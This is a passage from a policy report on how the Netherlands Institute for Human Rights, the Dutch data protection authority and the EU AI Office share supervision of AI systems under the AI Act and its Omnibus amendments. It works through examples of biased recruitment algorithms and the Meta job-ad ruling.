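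The next step depends on the cause. If the supplier never properly examined its training data for bias, the system breaks the Act's rules on data. The AP must then order the supplier to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. Retraining a model and checking the result may take longer than that, so the supplier may have to switch off the ranking for a while. The period starts only when the AP gives the order, and the evaluation before it has no deadline and could take months.

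If the supplier does too little in those 15 days, the AP must restrict or ban the system on the Dutch market. It must also notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. The AP could also fine the supplier.

If the supplier followed all the rules but the system is biased anyway, the AP consults the Institute under Article 82 and can still order measures. The AP sets the deadline for these measures itself, and the limit of 15 working days does not apply.

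Meanwhile the Institute gives its own ruling on whether the firm discriminated against this applicant. It does not have to wait for the AP, and the two can reach different conclusions. For example, if a recruiter ignored the system's score and rejected her for a legitimate reason, the Institute could clear the firm while the AP still found fault with the system. The AP's order would improve the system for later applicants, but it would not get her the job or any compensation. If the firm ignores an Institute ruling in her favour, she would have to go to court.

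### When the EU's AI Office is in charge

The AP would lose most of this role if the system belonged to a very large online platform. Since August 2026 the AI Office has had sole competence over the providers of AI systems that are part of such platforms. This matters for recruitment because 96 percent of employers in the Institute's employer survey posted vacancies through platforms such as LinkedIn, which the EU has designated as a very large online platform.

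The Institute has already handled a case of this kind. On 18 February 2025 it ruled that Meta Platforms Ireland had indirectly discriminated on the basis of sex in showing job advertisements to Facebook users in the Netherlands (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). The Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights organisation, had requested the ruling together with the campaign group Global Witness. The algorithm showed "typically female professions" mainly to women, and in the Institute's view Meta should have monitored and adjusted it (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, CNN).

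The Institute gave this ruling under Dutch equal-treatment law. It could do the same today, and the ruling would again be non-binding. From December 2027, however, the AI Act could also allow an authority to order Meta to change the algorithm. Annex III lists placing targeted job advertisements as a high-risk use, although Meta could argue that this does not cover a general advertising algorithm. If Annex III does cover the algorithm, the authority would be the AI Office in Brussels.

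The Institute cannot formally ask the AI Office to take up such a case, but a market surveillance authority can. The authority must send a reasoned request that sets out the facts and the suspected infringement, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. The Institute would have to convince the AP to send the request, which would go through the RDI as the Dutch contact point. Its other option is to submit an ordinary complaint to the Office, as the Clara Wichmann Foundation could also do.

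The Institute's role in the procedure also becomes less certain. The Act gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, but does not explicitly give it the same duty to cooperate fully with national fundamental-rights authorities. The Office must consult the authorities involved in applying the Act "where appropriate". Meta would report serious incidents to the Office, which must forward the information to the market surveillance authority in the provider's country, in Meta's case Ireland. The rule about informing fundamental-rights authorities applies to the Office with the necessary changes, so the Institute should still hear of an incident in the Netherlands, but the Act does not specify how.

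The procedure would probably also take longer than the AP's. The AI Office must first send the company its preliminary findings, may accept binding commitments instead of imposing a penalty, and gives the company a "reasonable period" to comply. But the AI Office can put far more pressure on a company like Meta, with periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

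Dutch employers who advertise on the platform stay under national supervision, so the AP would be responsible for any employer that counts as a deployer. A single discriminatory job advertisement could then involve the AI Office for the platform, the AP for the employer and the Institute for both.

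## What does the Institute say is needed to make the Act work in the Netherlands?

The Institute accepted its role under the AI Act on four conditions. One was extra money, which the government may still not have provided. In later papers, the Institute argued that the Act will protect people only if technical standards make its duties concrete and if those who build, use and supervise AI can recognise a threat to someone's rights. It published these views between September 2024 and March 2026, before the draft Dutch implementing act and the final Omnibus came out.

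### The conditions of September 2024

The Institute set out its conditions in a position paper of 27 September 2024 for a round table of the lower house's digital affairs committee. It wanted supervision to cover every right in the EU Charter, including social rights and access to legal protection, not just equal treatment and data protection. Nobody can tell in advance which rights AI will affect, so the Institute proposed excluding none and starting with those that seemed most at risk at the time.

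The government met this condition, at least formally, in its November 2024 list. The Institute also hoped to test AI against the Dutch constitution and human rights treaties, but for that it must rely mainly on its founding Act.

The Institute also wanted to act without waiting for complaints, by informing companies, public bodies and citizens, looking for risks, carrying out thematic studies, and advising on legislation even when not asked. It based its argument mainly on the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority demanded repayments that drove many wrongly accused parents into serious debt. The authority used a self-learning algorithm to help choose which applications to check, and the algorithm treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk.

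The Institute concluded from the scandal that responding to reports is not enough. It did not explain why, but one fairly obvious reason is that parents could hardly complain about an algorithm they did not know existed. On 18 October 2024 the Institute sent an advice letter on how to organise supervision. According to its December 2025 overview, it again asked for an active role in research, advice, spotting risks and public information, alongside individual cases.

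The AI Act does not require most of this work. The procedures in which market surveillance authorities must involve the Institute all concern particular systems or incidents. The Institute can do the rest under its founding Act, but it needs staff for it.

Besides money, the Institute's remaining condition was a clear division of tasks with the AP and the market surveillance authorities, including arrangements for sharing information. The draft implementing act only partly meets this condition, because it requires cooperation protocols but leaves it unclear whether there is a legal basis for sharing files.

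### Did the Institute get the money?

The Institute wrote in the position paper that it could take on the work without harming its existing statutory tasks only if it got extra staff and funds. It expected limited one-off funding in 2025 to prepare, and asked for permanent extra funding from 2026 that would increase in steps. It did not name an amount. The plan was to work out the costs with the AP in early 2025, in time for the cabinet to decide in that year's spring budget.

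The Dutch IT news site Computable reported that the AP and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure also asked for all the supervisors involved to get enough money and staff in time to start on schedule.

It is unclear whether the cabinet granted the Institute's request. In the overview, the Institute says that effective supervision depends on sufficient capacity, but does not mention a funding decision. The parliamentary motion of November 2026 suggests that long-term funding for AI supervision in general was still unsettled two years after the Institute asked for it.

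The postponement of the high-risk rules gives the government more time but disrupts the Institute's schedule. The Institute had planned to start supervising in 2026 and to evaluate the division of tasks, the cooperation and the funding in 2027. The rules for Annex III systems now start in December 2027, so there would be little practical experience to evaluate that year.

### Why a checklist is not enough

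The December 2025 overview, *Grondrechtenbescherming in de AI-verordening*, is the Institute's fullest account of the Act. It describes the law as of November 2025, and parts are out of date. For example, it lists eight prohibited AI practices, but there have been ten since 2 December 2026 because the Omnibus added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

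Its central argument, that no general checklist can establish whether an AI system respects fundamental rights, still holds. These rights come from many sources, including the EU Charter, the European Convention on Human Rights, the Dutch constitution and UN treaties. They also differ in force, since the right to private life lets people demand that the state stay out of their homes, while the right to housing only obliges the state to make an effort to provide it. Most rights primarily protect people against the government, so they apply more directly to a benefits office than to a manufacturer of smart solar panels.

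Two of the areas in Annex III show what a standard list could miss:

- **Employment.** An inspector would probably check personnel software for discrimination and privacy problems. The Institute points out that AI can also offer each worker personalised terms, which undermines collective bargaining, a right under the Charter.
- **Critical infrastructure.** Here the main concern is reliability. But if the heating fails in a cold winter, people in fragile health suffer most, and a technical fault can become a rights issue when some groups bear a disproportionate risk.

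The overview's policing example is less convincing. Since 2015 Amsterdam has used the Criminaliteits Anticipatie Systeem, which divides the city into a grid and predicts the risk of crime in each block. The Institute discusses it under high-risk systems for law enforcement. But the five law enforcement uses listed in Annex III concern people and evidence, and none clearly covers a system that scores places. The system may affect residents' rights without being high-risk under the Act.

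The Institute has developed its own framework for assessing risk profiling and wants the government to adopt a standard rights assessment, so it does not object to standard tools as such. Its claim is better read as the narrower one that no list can replace a judgement about a particular system and the people it affects.

### Standards and templates

Many of the Act's duties are abstract. For example, a provider must examine its training data for bias that could lead to discrimination, but the Act does not specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable. The European standardisation organisations, such as CEN-CENELEC, are therefore writing technical standards. Providers that follow them are presumed to comply with the Act. The Institute believes that the standards will largely determine what the high-risk requirements mean in practice, and that how well the requirements protect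 people will depend on how detailed and usable the standards are.

The European Parliament and Council also consider the standards essential, and cite their late arrival as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. They argue that companies would face much higher costs without the standards, and ask the Commission to have support measures ready "in due time". The start date is now fixed, so if the standards are late again, companies and inspectors will have to interpret the abstract duties themselves.

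The 2024 Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plans providers use to monitor their systems after sale. Under the Omnibus, the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The legislators want to let providers fit the plan to their own organisation. That is a reasonable aim, but a binding template would be more consistent with the Institute's argument. An authority comparing plans from twenty suppliers would find a common format easier.

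### A rights assessment for every government algorithm

The Institute wants Dutch public bodies to use one mandatory instrument to assess how all their AI and algorithms affect fundamental rights. This is its most concrete proposal for the Netherlands, and it appears in *Inbreng voor de deskundigenbijeenkomst Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie*, a paper of 3 February 2026 on the government's national digitalisation strategy of July 2025.

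The Netherlands already has a human rights impact assessment for algorithms, the *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (IAMA), which researchers at Utrecht University and the interior ministry published in 2021. The government strongly recommends it but does not require it. In 2022 a large majority in the lower house called for such assessments to be mandatory, and in July 2023 the responsible state secretary promised to consider this together with the duties that would follow from the AI Act. Waiting made some sense, because a separate Dutch requirement could have made public bodies do much the same assessment twice.

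The Institute argues that Article 27 of the Act, which requires public bodies and certain companies to assess high-risk systems before using them, does not solve the problem. It objects, among other things, that Article 27 prescribes no form, so each body can decide how to comply. This seems overstated, because the AI Office has to develop a template and Article 27 requires organisations to send the completed template to the market surveillance authority. The Omnibus keeps that requirement but lets organisations refer to an existing data protection assessment.

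The other objection, that Article 27 covers only high-risk systems, is stronger. A simple algorithm that selects citizens for a fraud check may not count as AI under the Act, but it affects the people it selects just as much.

The Omnibus has since strengthened the case for a Dutch rule by delaying the Article 27 duty from August 2026, the date given in the paper, to December 2027. For high-risk systems that public authorities already use by then, the European Parliament and Council set a final deadline of 2 August 2030, unless a significant design change brings them under the rules sooner. A benefits office could therefore use an older risk-profiling system for years before the AI Act requires an assessment.

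In the same paper, the Institute calls easier access to data a fine aim, but criticises the strategy for presenting legal, social and ethical considerations in data sharing between government bodies as obstacles to remove. It regards these considerations as a layer of protection between citizen and state. It also wants the strategy to prioritise digital access for people with disabilities, because many government websites and apps do not meet the existing requirements.

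### Who has to understand fundamental rights?

According to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' English summary of the overview, success depends "above all" on the skills of providers, deployers and supervisors. Even good standards help little if the people applying them miss the problem. The three groups also rely on one another. The provider has to foresee risks while designing the system and describe them in the instructions. The deployer knows better who will be affected and can notice risks that the provider missed. The market surveillance authority has to recognise a rights problem before it can involve the Institute.

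Suppose a recruitment tool penalises career breaks, and its provider does not realise that this puts women at a disadvantage. The provider will not mention the problem in the instructions, and an employer that trusts the tool's ranking of candidates may not notice it. The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a human can oversee them, but the Institute notes that people tend to trust automated systems too much.

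AI literacy is the knowledge that staff need to work responsibly with AI. Article 4 of the Act has covered it since February 2025, for systems at every level of risk. In an article of 1 August 2025, the Institute argued that AI literacy also means human rights literacy. Many of the risks staff have to understand are risks to people's rights, as it explains in the overview, so technical knowledge is not enough. In its February 2026 paper, the Institute said that civil servants should learn about fundamental rights and that the government's planned AI competence centre should hire experts in them.

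The Act's definition includes awareness of the harm AI can cause, which supports this reading. The definition does not specify how much a recruiter or a benefits official should know, and the Institute accepts that this depends on the job, the system and the people affected.

### What became of the Institute's points on the Omnibus?

On 13 March 2026 the Institute wrote to the Dutch Senate about the Omnibus. Apart from its objection to the new Article 77, the letter was fairly hopeful. The Institute saw promising signs in the Council on literacy, registration and sensitive data, and the final text largely confirmed them:

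| | 2024 Act | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Organisations must do their best to ensure a sufficient level | The Commission and governments encourage it | Organisations must take measures to support it, but need not guarantee a level |
| Registration of Annex III systems that the provider considers not high-risk | Required | Abolished | Required, with less information |
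| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Providers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | Also other providers and deployers, if necessary | Also other providers and deployers, if strictly necessary |

Organisations still have a duty to support AI literacy, but it is weaker than in 2024. The European Parliament and Council argue that a strict duty does not suit every organisation and burdens small companies in particular. They want the Commission and the member states to help with training and examples. Organisations must still consider the people on whom they use AI, so the Institute can keep arguing that staff need to know about those people's rights. But it will be harder to show that an employer who offers one short general course has broken the law.

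**Registration** here concerns systems in an Annex III area that the provider considers exempt, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement itself, and the public EU database lets outsiders see that it has done so. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* describes the public overview of AI systems for recruitment as limited and suggests registration as a remedy.

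The legislators kept the duty to register exempt systems for public accountability, but wanted to make it more proportionate because these systems should not pose a significant risk. They removed the provider's summary of why it considers the system exempt and the list of countries where the system is available. This makes the database less useful for finding exempt recruitment tools on the Dutch market. The provider must still document its reasons, and the market surveillance authority can request them. Private employers do not have to register the systems they use, so the database will not show applicants which employer uses which tool.

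To find out whether a system disadvantages people of a certain ethnic origin or religion, a company often needs data about those characteristics, which privacy law strictly protects. When the AI Act was still a proposal, the Institute noted in a paper that the EU's general privacy law seemed to offer no basis for using such data to remove bias.

The 2024 Act gave providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using sensitive data to correct bias, and the Omnibus extends it to other providers and to deployers. The legislators argue that bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system, or in systems that are not high-risk, such as some tools for assessing permit applications. The Institute welcomed signs that the Council would narrow the Commission's proposal, and the final text restores the stricter necessity test. An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including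 synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also restrict access to the data, not share the data with other parties, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

These safeguards protect applicants, but they could complicate a later investigation. If an employer has deleted the data, the Institute cannot repeat the analysis and may have to rely on the employer's own report. The Omnibus also does not require these other organisations to look for bias.

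**Impact assessments.** The Institute did not get the impact assessments it asked for. It complained that the Commission had published none for the AI Omnibus or for the Digital Omnibus, a parallel proposal on data rules. It argued that without them nobody could properly judge how the changes would affect citizens' rights, or even how much they would reduce the burden on companies. The Senate committees had raised the same problem in February.

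In the recitals of the final regulation, the European Parliament and Council refer to consultations and data on compliance costs, but give no figures. They state that the changes simplify the Act without lowering the level of protection. They had little time before the high-risk rules were originally due to start, which justifies a quick decision on the dates. The short time is a weaker reason for changing the rules on AI literacy and sensitive data in the same regulation, since they could have postponed the high-risk rules first and assessed those changes separately.
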